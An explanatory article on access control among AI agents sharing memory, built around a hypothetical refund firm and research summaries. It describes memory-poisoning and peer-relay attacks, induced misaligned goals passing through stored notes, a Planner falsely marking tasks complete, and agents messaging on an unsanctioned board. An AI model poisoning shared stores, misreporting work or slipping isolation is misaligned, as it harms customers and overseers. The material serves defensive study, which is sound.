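# Trust and access control among AI agents that share state

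## What it means for agents to share state and to be trusted with it

Access control among AI agents is the practice of deciding which agents in a group may read or change their shared data, and which must send their requests through a check. The problem is older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed an early form of it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. The problem has returned because firms now put several AI agents on one job and give them a common memory, folder or task list. One of those agents may be careless, another may read email from strangers, and all of them act on what they find in the shared data.

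### Agents and the data they have in common

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) inside a program that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it chooses. In each round, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe it, the agent observes its surroundings, may retrieve something from memory, computes an action, receives feedback and may update its memory. The action can be a piece of text, a plan, a call to a tool such as a search engine, a message to another agent, or a change to the environment, which includes editing a memory that other agents use. In their notation, agent $i$ chooses its action at time $t$ as

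$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, Q)$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $m$ is what it has retrieved from memory, $Q$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for turning those inputs into an action. Anyone who can alter $m$ can therefore alter the action without changing the model or the task.

With several agents, part of $m$ comes from the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the context of agent $i$ as the union of two retrievals, one from its private memory and one from a common pool:

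$$\text{context}_i(t) = R(M_i, q_i) \cup R(M_{\text{shared}}, q_i)$$

$R$ is the retrieval step and $q_i$ is the agent's query. Both sets of results enter the same context, and the formula has no term for who wrote each item. One agent writes a finding and another retrieves it later, without the two ever contacting each other.

Shared state, then, means any data that more than one agent reads or writes and that affects what they do next. The shared store is the place that holds it. In practice it takes several forms:

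- A memory store holds notes that outlast a single session. In Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a directory. The agent edits it with ordinary file tools, and changes stay in sync across all sessions that share the store.
- Ordinary files and databases count too, whenever more than one agent works on them: a code repository, say, or a customer list.
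- A task board lists work to do. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* covers an experimental feature in which several copies of a coding agent share such a list. An agent that finishes one task takes the next free one. When it marks a task complete, the software unblocks every task that was waiting only for that one, so a false "completed" releases real work.
- A message pool, or blackboard, is a public space where agents post what they have to say. In the system of *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), the agents communicate only through the blackboard and have no memory modules of their own.

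The store can be a separate piece of infrastructure or, as *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) points out, a public area inside one agent's own memory.

Sharing a store differs from passing messages in who is meant to read an item and how long it stays in use. A message has an addressee. For example, the teams in Anthropic's coding tool have mailboxes beside their task list, which an agent uses to write to a teammate by name. An agent that writes to a store may not know who will read the entry, or when, and the reader may not know who wrote it. Unlike a wrong message, which misleads its recipient, a wrong entry can mislead every agent that retrieves it, including agents that join the job next month. The technical difference is smaller than this suggests, since each of those mailboxes is itself a file on disk.

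Messages are not inherently safe either. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that one agent's message should remain a "bounded contribution" for other agents, not an instruction they follow without verifying it. Agents forward, summarise and save messages, and saving a bad message turns it into bad shared state, which is harder to undo.

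*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares a common memory pool with separate memories that agents synchronise selectively. The pool makes reuse easy, but agents overwrite each other's data and read stale facts. Separate memories isolate agents better but become inconsistent with one another. Yu, Ni and colleagues say most real systems fall between these two designs. They also find that frameworks don't fully specify basic access rules, such as whether one agent may read or write to another's long-term memory.

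### A firm with four agents

For example, a firm that sells to business customers and sometimes owes them refunds might run four agents on one shared store. The store would hold customer records (including each customer's bank account for refunds), a task board and free-form notes.

| Agent | Job | What it reads | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Sorts incoming email and updates customer records | Email that anyone can send | Strangers choose its input |
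| Research | Looks up facts about customers | The firm's archive and the store | Runs on a cheap model and often errs |
| Planner | Turns open matters into tasks for the others | The store | Decides what happens next |
| Payments | Pays refunds | The store | Can move money |

The Planner is an orchestrator, which means it hands out subtasks to other agents and collects their results. It may pass those results along without examining them, so being an orchestrator does not alone make it a checkpoint.

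The easiest way to set this up is to let all four agents write everywhere. Intake can then correct a phone number as soon as a customer mentions it, Research can fill in a missing address, and Payments can mark a refund as paid. Nobody has to draw up rules, and no job stalls at night because an agent lacks a permission. Existing tools make sharing easy. Google Cloud compares the shared session state in its agent framework to a digital whiteboard, where one agent writes a result and others read it. Anthropic's memory stores attach with read and write access unless the developer asks for read-only. Developers can set finer limits, but they have to choose them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organisation alongside writable stores for individual users.

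With open write access, one wrong bank detail travels like this:

1. An email arrives in the name of an existing customer and announces a new bank account. Intake writes the new number into the customer's record.
2. The Planner sees that the firm owes this customer 8,400 euros and posts a task to pay the refund.
3. Payments takes the task, reads the account number from the record and sends the money.

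Each agent has stayed within its job. Payments read only a field in the firm's own records, not the email. Intake has no power to move money, but whoever wrote the email has used it to decide where the money goes, through Payments, which does have that power. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. Research could start the same chain without any email by confusing two customers with similar names, and steps two and three would be identical.

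### Reliability is a measurement, trust is a decision

Reliability is the measured rate at which an agent does a given kind of task correctly. It can vary by task for the same agent. The Research agent might be right about postal addresses 97% of the time but about who owns a company only 80% of the time. Trust is the decision to let an agent act without a check. That decision depends on the agent's reliability, how exposed it is to outsiders, and how much harm a failure would do.

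In the example, the firm can't decide what an agent should be allowed to change from its accuracy alone. Intake may well be the most accurate of the four agents, but strangers write its input, so the firm would be unwise to let it change bank accounts unchecked. The firm can let Research, the least accurate, write notes freely, provided that no agent pays anyone based on a note.

Anderson saw the same confusion in the computer networks of 1972. Machines accepted each other's communications as valid "on the questionable basis that the other computer has a high security reliability", and a malicious user who gained control of one machine could compromise the entire network. There is also a statistical reason not to base trust on a test score. If Intake mishandles one ordinary email in a thousand, its errors fall more or less anywhere, and most do little damage. An attacker instead looks for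 wording that makes the agent fail and uses it to target the one field he gains from changing. An agent that scores 99.9 per cent in testing can therefore fail every time on the attacker's email.

Agents fail in different ways, and the cause affects which remedy will help. A faulty agent makes mistakes that nobody intended. For example, the Research agent copies one Miller's account number into another Miller's record.

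A compromised agent is one that an outsider steers, often through prompt injection, which is text in the agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an email to Intake might contain a line that leads it to change another customer's record. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a security researcher reports a real case with a coding agent, in which a developer's routine approval of a software installation let planted content into the agent's persistent memory, where it could shape later sessions. An outsider can also steer an agent with false information. Jing and colleagues observe that corrupted evidence is often the problem in systems that retrieve documents. The announcement of a new bank account above is an example, since it is a false statement that Intake records.

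A misaligned agent pursues aims that its operators did not intend, with no outsider involved. Suppose the firm trained the Planner to close as many tasks as possible, and the Planner now marks "confirm the new account by phone" as done although nobody has called. A single instance looks just like a fault, but the behavior will recur wherever the shortcut helps the Planner close tasks, and the agent may have a reason to conceal its aim.

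A safeguard against one of these can be worthless against another. Bank account numbers often contain check digits, and a program that tests them will catch many of Research's copying errors, but it will never catch a fraudster who supplies a valid account of his own. Anderson made this complaint about the commercial systems of his day, whose designers had assumed a benign environment and so built controls to contain accidents and errors. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined protection to exclude features that only prevent mistakes, and warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. All four agents are legitimate users of the firm's store, so keeping strangers out is not enough to protect it.

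### Integrity, confidentiality and least privilege

The store needs both integrity, which means that data has changed only in permitted and correct ways, and confidentiality, which means that data reaches only those entitled to it. The swapped account number is a loss of integrity. If Intake answered one customer's email with another customer's balance, that would be a loss of confidentiality. Protecting integrity requires control over writing, and protecting confidentiality requires control over reading. Both controls are needed because an intruder can sabotage information without being able to see it, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, and because an agent with read-only access can still leak data.

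To protect either property, the firm needs to know each item's scope and provenance. Scope is the set of agents entitled to see or change the item, and provenance is the record of who wrote it and what it was derived from. In step three, Payments had no provenance for the number, so one that Intake took from an email looked the same as one that an employee had confirmed by phone.

The oldest guide for setting scopes is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused.

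In one example, an airline reservation agent may book and cancel seats for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The restriction is based on what the reservation agent's job requires and implies no doubt about his honesty or competence.

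For the four agents, the principle is fairly clear about bank details. Payments has to read account numbers and mark refunds as paid, but it doesn't need to change account numbers. Intake has to record that a customer wrote about a new account, but it doesn't need to write to the field that Payments uses to pay. If Intake can't write to that field, the false notice becomes a claim waiting for someone to confirm it. Anthropic also advises developers to limit write access to memory stores where appropriate, though its stated reason is housekeeping, since limiting access makes it easier to see which sessions make a store grow.

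A system can keep track of permissions at either end. It can attach to each item a list of who may use it, or it can give each agent a capability, which in security is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. (The word has nothing to do here with what a model is able to do.)

### The check itself

Permissions need something to enforce them. An agent has direct access when it reads or writes the shared store subject only to its standing permissions. Otherwise, its requests go through a mediator, a component that checks each request and then carries it out, changes it or refuses it. A mediator may be ordinary code, a model or a person.

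Both arrangements rest on an idea that Anderson set out under the name of the reference monitor: the system validates every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what that user or program may do. He pictured the list as a matrix, with a row for each party that seeks access, a column for each thing it might reach, and in each cell the operations allowed, such as read or write. The check has to meet four conditions:

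- It is always invoked, on every request.
- Nobody can get around it by another path.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson listed the first, third and fourth as design requirements and added the ban on circumvention where he described what a proof of security must show.

He then showed how a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, fell short. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system to read input or write output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is considered the check, then the check and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. That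 was far too many to test completely, and intruders in test exercises had already broken into the operating system.

The conditions apply to the firm almost unchanged. If Intake can open the customer records folder with its ordinary file tools, it can bypass a mediator placed in front of the records. If the access rules sit among the notes that all four agents can edit, any of them can rewrite the rules. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempted from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to test. A firm that exempts the Planner for speed therefore adds a language model that reads everybody's notes to its security apparatus. The fourth condition favours a short program that checks the agent, the field and the operation against a table over a large language model that judges whether a request looks reasonable, because only the short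 program can be tested completely.

Even a perfect reference monitor checks only whether an agent is allowed to make a change, not whether the new account number is correct. If the rules allow Intake to write to the payment field, the monitor will let Intake enter the fraudster's number every time.

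## What one bad agent does to a shared store

In the refund example, Payments sends money to the fraudster because it finds his account number in the firm's own records. Payments might have hesitated if Intake had passed the number on in a message that mentioned the email it came from. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) measured how much difference this can make by giving a team of agents the same false claim either as a remark from a teammate or as part of the stored record of an earlier task the team had solved. The claim often changed the team's answer when it was in the record, but seldom when it came as a remark.

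### A false claim inside a past success

The team answered multiple-choice questions with three agents, all running on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent answered alone, read the other two answers and then revised its own. The majority answer after revision became the team's answer. Whenever that answer was right, the system saved the whole discussion in a shared store. Before each new question, it retrieved the three saved discussions on the most similar questions and showed them to every agent, with a note that each came from a verified success.

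One of the three agents was malicious. It knew one question that would come up later and the wrong answer it was supposed to bring about, though it didn't know the right answer. It couldn't write to the store or edit anything in it. All it could do was take part in discussions like its teammates, and the attack needed nothing more:

1. The malicious agent looked through the ten questions that came before the target and chose three that resembled it.
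2. It answered those three properly and added a false claim that bore only on the target, so the team still got the current question right.
3. The system saved the discussion as a success, with the false claim in it.
4. When the target question arrived, the system retrieved the discussion for the whole team, and the malicious agent urged the others to apply the claim.

Ahn and Chang tested this on 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning in 14 disciplines, TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and MedMCQA uses questions from medical entrance exams. They took the questions that the team answered correctly without an attack and counted how many it answered with the attacker's wrong answer under attack. They repeated the tests with G-Memory, an existing memory system for agent teams that sorts and condenses past discussions before reusing them.

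| Share of correct answers that the attack changed | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple store: claim in a stored record, attacker present | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Simple store: claim in a stored record, attacker gone | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Simple store: claim stated directly, nothing planted | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| G-Memory: claim in a stored record, attacker present | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
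| G-Memory: claim in a stored record, attacker gone | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
| G-Memory: claim stated directly, nothing planted | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |

With the simple store, the team's correct answers on MedMCQA fell from 67 to 12. When the malicious agent made the same claim in the target discussion, with nothing in the store to support it, its teammates mostly rejected it. Ahn and Chang also tried two older attacks in which a bad agent argues for the wrong answer during the discussion, and neither changed more than 18.1% of the answers on any benchmark in this setting. Part of that 18.1% may be ordinary error. It comes from TruthfulQA, where each question has only one wrong option, so any mistake by the team counts as a success for the attacker.

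The trials without the attacker matter most to anyone who runs a shared store. In these, an honest agent replaced the malicious one before the target question, so no agent was left to argue for the false claim. The stored record alone still changed about half of the MedMCQA answers and 60% of those on TruthfulQA. The firm could pay the wrong customer because of a note its Research agent had left, even after switching that agent off.

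A harmful message can also spread widely if each agent passes it on. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, cite a simulation in which a harmful input spread through one-to-one chats in populations of up to a million agents. But a bad entry in a shared store only has to be read by one later agent, possibly long after the agent that wrote it has left.

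### Why the team believes its own record

Agents in a discussion can see which teammate made a claim and weigh it against their own answers. Once the claim is stored in the record of a question the team answered correctly, agents give it the team's credibility instead of the author's. A false claim does not deserve that credibility, because the system verified only the final answer to the earlier question, which did not depend on the claim.

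One MMLU-Pro question asked for a net price after discounts. When the malicious agent stated its wrong figure directly, a teammate redid the sum, got $4,210.78 and blamed the difference on bad arithmetic. When the false claim appeared in a retrieved record instead, a teammate again got $4,210.78 but chose the wrong figure, $4,738.42, because the record appeared to apply to this case. Similarly, on a medical question about which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease, an agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but deferred to the record.

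Ahn and Chang found a similar pattern in the probabilities that a second model assigned to each answer. They used Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, because OpenAI's model doesn't expose these probabilities. After reading a poisoned record, and before the malicious agent had contributed anything, the honest agents gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.61. This rose to 0.86 once the malicious agent argued for that answer. When the malicious agent made the claim without a poisoned record to support it, the probability was only 0.03.

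Gemma4-31B was better than gpt-5.4-nano at rejecting a teammate's false claim but worse at rejecting a stored one. With the simple store, the direct claim changed at most 7.6% of Gemma's answers on any benchmark, while the stored claim changed between 87.8% and 92.6%. So agents that reject each other's false claims may still accept false claims from their shared store.

Credibility as an explanation is consistent with these results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because stored claims differed from spoken ones in several ways. Agents saw a stored claim before they had formed their own view, they could see it in up to three records, and the system told them that the records were verified successes. A run with the same records and the author's name attached to each statement would help to separate these influences.

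Lin and colleagues describe related effects in other systems, where a program that summarises conversations can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact, even though it is authorised to write the summary. In one benchmark they cover, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and agents relied on the claim less when the researchers edited the notes. This can happen without an attacker. If Intake writes "new account number" where the customer wrote "I think we may be changing banks", later readers won't see that the customer was unsure.

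### Where a stored claim loses its force

For the attack to work, the system has to store the false claim, retrieve it at the right moment and show it to agents who then follow it. The overall rate is the product of the three:

$$P(\text{changed}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

With the simple store, this comes to 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 ≈ 0.325 for MMLU-Pro and 0.985 × 1.000 × 0.803 ≈ 0.791 for MedMCQA. Most of the difference is in the last factor. The agents could often work out an MMLU-Pro answer themselves and notice that the record was wrong, but they had to rely on the record for any medical fact they didn't already know. Like those medical facts, most of the firm's data can't be worked out by reasoning. Payments can recompute the size of a refund from the invoices, but it has to look up a customer's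 account number.

With G-Memory, storage still succeeded almost every time, but retrieval fell to between 51% and 58%. G-Memory gives the agents one past discussion and three general lessons, while the simple store gives them three full discussions, so the false claim has fewer chances to reach them. The poisoned record's advantage over a spoken claim also shrinks. On TruthfulQA, a poisoned record with no attacker present changed 13.9% of the answers, compared with 25.3% when the attacking agent simply stated the claim. Whether a store does more harm than a message therefore depends on how much of what an agent wrote reaches the next reader intact.

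Ahn and Chang also tried an auditor. A somewhat larger model, gpt-5.4-mini, read the transcripts afterwards and scored each one for suspicious behavior. They counted an attack as a failure if the auditor flagged the target discussion or any of the three discussions chosen for planting. By this measure, with the simple store, the share of changed answers fell from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA. On MedMCQA it fell only from 79.1% to 67.2%, and the auditor flagged a planting discussion in just 3.0% of episodes. False medical claims read much like true ones, so the auditor, which lacked medical expertise, had little basis for flagging them.

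The auditor would probably do worse in real use. On MMLU-Pro, it flagged the target discussion in 51.8% of episodes and the planting discussions in 27.7%, but a flag on the target discussion comes after the team has given its wrong answer. The auditor also didn't stop anything from entering the store. Ahn and Chang ran it only on attacked episodes, so their results don't show how often it would flag an honest team.

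### How far these numbers carry over

The attacker in this experiment had a large advantage because it knew the order of the questions, which one to target and which wrong answer to aim for. An attacker on the firm's store would have to guess which customer will be owed a refund next month. Ahn and Chang ran each condition only once, on 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little. They didn't test a frontier model, an open-ended task or agents that use tools.

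The size of the store matters as well. It held at most ten earlier discussions, of which the system retrieved three. An attacker who planted its claim in three of the ten at random would still have hit at least one of the three most similar with probability

$$1 - \binom{7}{3}\Big/\binom{10}{3} \approx 70.8\%$$

In a store with a thousand records, the same blind guess would succeed less than 1% of the time. A determined attacker can partly overcome these odds. Lin and colleagues cite AgentPoison, an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time with fewer than one in a thousand entries poisoned, but that attacker could write directly to the collection and optimised the entries for the attack.

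Other features of the experiment made the attack harder than it might be in practice. The simple store admitted only discussions whose answer matched an answer key, so the malicious agent had to keep the team's answers correct while it planted its claim. Firms don't have answer keys, so their agents would also save work that only looked successful.

Outsiders may find the store harder to alter than team members do. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that, in tests on two agent systems and four models, text from outside rarely led an agent to overwrite its own trusted files. Harmful content already in those files, however, could steer the agent and persist across sessions. Together with Ahn and Chang's results, this suggests guarding the step where a claim first enters the store, since agents are much less suspicious of it afterwards.

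### Agents that obey a peer

A request's origin can also be lost when one agent passes it directly to another. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this on 18 models current in mid-2025. Each model controlled an agent that could run commands on a computer, and the researchers tried to get it to install a harmful program. The request reached the agent from a user, in a document it looked up, or through another agent that had read such a document.

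Seventeen of the 18 models obeyed the user, 15 obeyed the document and all 18 obeyed the other agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models will do for a peer what they refuse to do for a human. The results support this, but only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused the user and then obeyed the peer. Two more, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Llama 3.3, refused the document but not the user. The other 15 obeyed all three.

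The counts also favor the attacker, because Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The success rates of individual wordings give a better comparison of the routes. The most effective wording through a document succeeded 78% of the time, while the most effective through a peer, which was a different wording, succeeded every time.

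Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to the trust that models place in other agents, but their setup allows for a simpler explanation. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it received the bare command without the pushy wording used in the other tests. A model that had learned to recognise manipulative text would therefore have found none. On this reading, the first agent removed the manipulative wording when it summarised the attack, much as a summary in a store removes a customer's doubt.

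Either way, the firm can't count on Payments to refuse a bad request just because its model usually does. If the Planner reads a planted note and turns it into an ordinary task on the board, Payments sees a routine instruction from the Planner. Newer models may well behave differently in this test, and the exact rates are probably out of date. But the loss of context between the agents comes from the system's design, and a better model in Payments can't recover information that the Planner never passed on.

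The second agent's tools made a large difference. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with a tool meant only for checking a network connection. All three still passed the harmful command along when it came from a user or a document. None did when it came from a peer, because the second agent took only the address it needed from the message and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool that could start other programs, all three obeyed the peer again.

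### Damage without an attacker

Most bad entries in a working store will come from ordinary mistakes. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) studied what happens when information is damaged before the agents start work. They used 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions, all with attached files such as spreadsheets, reports, images or recordings. Several specialised agents, including one for validation, shared a workspace, and a coordinating model selected which agent acted next.

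Mazhar and colleagues damaged the data that the software had extracted from the files, for example by swapping columns in a table or adding the kind of errors that text recognition makes. They paired each damaged run with a clean run of the same task and collected 614 pairs across three models. For each pair, they checked whether the answer had changed and whether the agents had taken a different route to it.

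To compare routes, they reduced each run to a sequence of events, such as which agent acted, which tool it called and whether the call worked. They then counted the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the clean sequence $S$ into the damaged one $\tilde{S}$, and divided by the length of the longer sequence:

$$d = \frac{\text{edits}(S, \tilde{S})}{\max(|S|, |\tilde{S}|)}$$

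A value of 0 means the agents took the same steps, and 1 means the runs had nothing in common. When Mazhar and colleagues repeated clean runs on 20 of the tasks, the runs differed by only 0.05 on average, so most of the larger differences must come from the damage.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same route | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different route | 40.3% | 39.9% |

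More than half of the damaged runs ended with a different answer. The 15.3% that did so along the normal route are the hardest to catch. In one task with an image, a watermark caused the team to leave several fractions out of its answer. The same agents acted in the same order and called the same tools as in the clean run. Nothing crashed, and an operator monitoring for errors or delays would have seen a normal job.

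Token use is a poor warning sign as well. The silent failures used about as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as the clean runs. Runs that recovered used 1.5 times as many at the median, because the agents retried steps and checked each other's work. In one spreadsheet task, stray symbols in the number cells increased the job from three steps to nine, but the agents still reached the right answer. A firm that cuts off long-running jobs to save money would stop some of these recoveries and let the silent failures through.

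Mazhar and colleagues damaged the input in every one of these runs, so their percentages don't measure how often such damage occurs in practice. They also kept the arrangement of the agents fixed and made no comparison with agents that share nothing, so their results can't show that the shared workspace caused the errors. They do show that downstream agents often fail to notice bad data that looks well-formed. The Research agent creates this kind of data when it copies one Miller's account number into another Miller's record.

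### Goals that pass from one agent to the next

The evidence on misaligned agents is more artificial. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, asked whether an agent with an unwanted goal could leave that goal in stored memory for a later agent to carry out. Current models don't generally pursue the goals they studied, so the researchers induced these goals through instructions in the first agent's prompt.

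Das and colleagues built 20 scenarios, each with two sessions, and tried them on 11 models. In the first session, a misaligned agent worked on a harmless task and could write to memory, but it lacked the tool or permission to act on its goal. In the second, a new agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task read that memory and could take the action. They counted a success only if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second acted on it. In one scenario, a model at a bank's fraud desk could freeze the account of a customer whom the file showed to be innocent.

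When the prompt stated the goal, the goal passed from one agent to the next and led to the action in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only what the agent cared about, with no goal and no instruction to store anything. Both figures exclude Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked most of the scenarios. With the goal stated, the rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

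For each model and scenario, Das and colleagues used an automated search to look for a prompt that produced the behavior, then replayed the best one eight times. The results therefore don't estimate how often the behavior would happen by itself, and they claim only that the effect exists. Some of the prompts that stated the goal also suggested that the agent carry it into later sessions.

The tests give some idea of how well such a goal persists in a store. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario, with up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the last. In eight of these the memory grew a great deal, and in five of the eight the last agent still acted on the goal about as often as if it had just been written. The goal's influence faded in the other three, which involved the most harmful goals of the ten. In one of the three, an agent in the eleventh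 session recognised the note as hostile and used the same store to pass a warning to later agents.

A goal could also move from a weaker model to a stronger one. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on a goal in one of eight runs when an earlier copy of itself had left the note, and in five of eight when the much smaller GPT-5 Mini had left it. The stronger model wrote such notes less readily, but it often followed one it found. A firm therefore gains less than it might expect from giving its best model the most sensitive job if a cheaper model writes to the same memory.

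Das and colleagues then tried two defences on 156 combinations of model and scenario, where the goal had led to action in 71% of runs. Using a model to screen each note before storage cut this to 34%. The screening worked best on notes that spelled out something plainly harmful and missed many that read like an ordinary office policy. Removing the memory tool altogether cut the rate to 11%, although the agents still wrote the goal into a file in 74% of sessions. The rate fell mainly because later agents were less likely to read the goal. The system had loaded memory into every new session automatically, whereas an agent had to come across the file while working.

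There is very little evidence on misalignment that nobody induced. In July 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. A rate can't be estimated from one incident, and controlled tests have so far not produced one either. When Das and colleagues gave the first agent a neutral prompt, no agent pursued the unwanted goal in any combination of model and scenario. However, they looked only for 20 goals chosen in advance, so they would not have counted an agent that acquired a different one.

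## How the arrangement of agents limits or spreads errors

How far a wrong entry spreads depends on which agents read it and whether any of them can check it against other information. Both depend on how the team is arranged. Research on agent teams mostly uses five arrangements. To compare them, suppose the Research agent has confused two customers named Miller and reports the wrong account number for a refund.

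- In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. Research tells the Planner, the Planner tells Payments, and Payments pays the wrong Miller. Nobody after Research sees the original document, so a later agent can catch the slip only if it happens to know the right number.
- In a star, every agent reports to one agent in the middle, here the Planner. The Planner might notice that Intake has a different number for this Miller and stop the refund. If it forwards everything without looking, the star is no safer than the chain, and the Planner's own mistakes reach everyone.
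- A tree is a star with more layers. If Research works under a team leader, its slip stays in that branch until the leader reports it upwards. After that it looks like the finding of a whole team.
- In an all-to-all arrangement, also called a mesh, every agent hears from every other. Intake can object to the number, but the others may already have adopted it.
- Independent agents never hear from each other. Three of them might each work out the refund from the original documents, and a slip by one can't mislead the other two. The result then depends on how the system combines their answers.

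A majority vote is the simplest way to combine them. If each of three agents is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

Three copies of the same model will probably share some of their mistakes, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

A shared store adds connections that these diagrams leave out. If Research writes the wrong number into the customer's record and Payments reads it, the error reaches Payments in one step, even if every message has to go through the Planner. Agents with open access to one store are in effect all connected to each other. Most of the experiments below used messages instead of a shared store, so their results may understate the danger, because agents readily believed planted records in Ahn and Chang's tests.

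### Five arrangements on equal compute

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents that debated all-to-all, a star with an orchestrator that cross-checked the results, and a hybrid in which the star's outer agents could also talk to each other. The revised version covers 260 configurations, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every configuration had the same budget, on average 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a team couldn't do better just by reasoning more.

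Kim and colleagues measure how a team multiplies errors in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The task-level measure compares how often the team and a single agent fail:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - \text{success rate of the team}}{1 - \text{success rate of one agent}}$$

The trace-level measure estimates, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent agents score 17.2, all-to-all teams 7.8, hybrids 5.1, and the team with a central orchestrator 4.4.

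A single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, so the 17.2 and the 4.4 can't mean 17.2 and 4.4 times as many failed tasks, although people often quote them as if they counted mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's task failure rate to a single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the same paper (46.6% for one agent, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for the star) give ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the star. On average, then, the star failed about as often as one agent working alone.

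It's also unclear what the 17.2 measures, because independent agents send each other no messages and the paper elsewhere reports their rate of coordination failures as zero. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the trace-level measure had no significant effect on success by itself (p = 0.658).

The independent teams also had a handicap that a real system could easily avoid, because the experiment concatenated their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. It therefore doesn't show whether an orchestrator beats a plain majority vote.

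The breakdown by type of error is more useful for someone designing a team:

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent | All-to-all | Central orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Leaves out facts established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Lets calculation errors build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstands or clashes with another agent | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

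The orchestrator helped most with omissions, perhaps because it saw every agent's results together, and less with arithmetic. The hybrid team had the most channels and a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, so adding channels can create errors as well as catch them.

### The price of a central check

A single agent needed an average of 7.2 reasoning turns per task. Independent agents needed 11.4, or 58% more, and the team with a central orchestrator needed 27.7, or 285% more. Kim and colleagues describe these percentages in one place as message traffic, but they match the increases in turns, and the independent agents exchanged no messages. The token budget was fixed, so more turns left fewer tokens for reasoning in each. The averages work out to roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the orchestrated team.

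Whether this was worthwhile depended on the task. The table shows the single agent's success rate and each team's percentage change relative to it.

| Benchmark task | One agent | Central orchestrator | Independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
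| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

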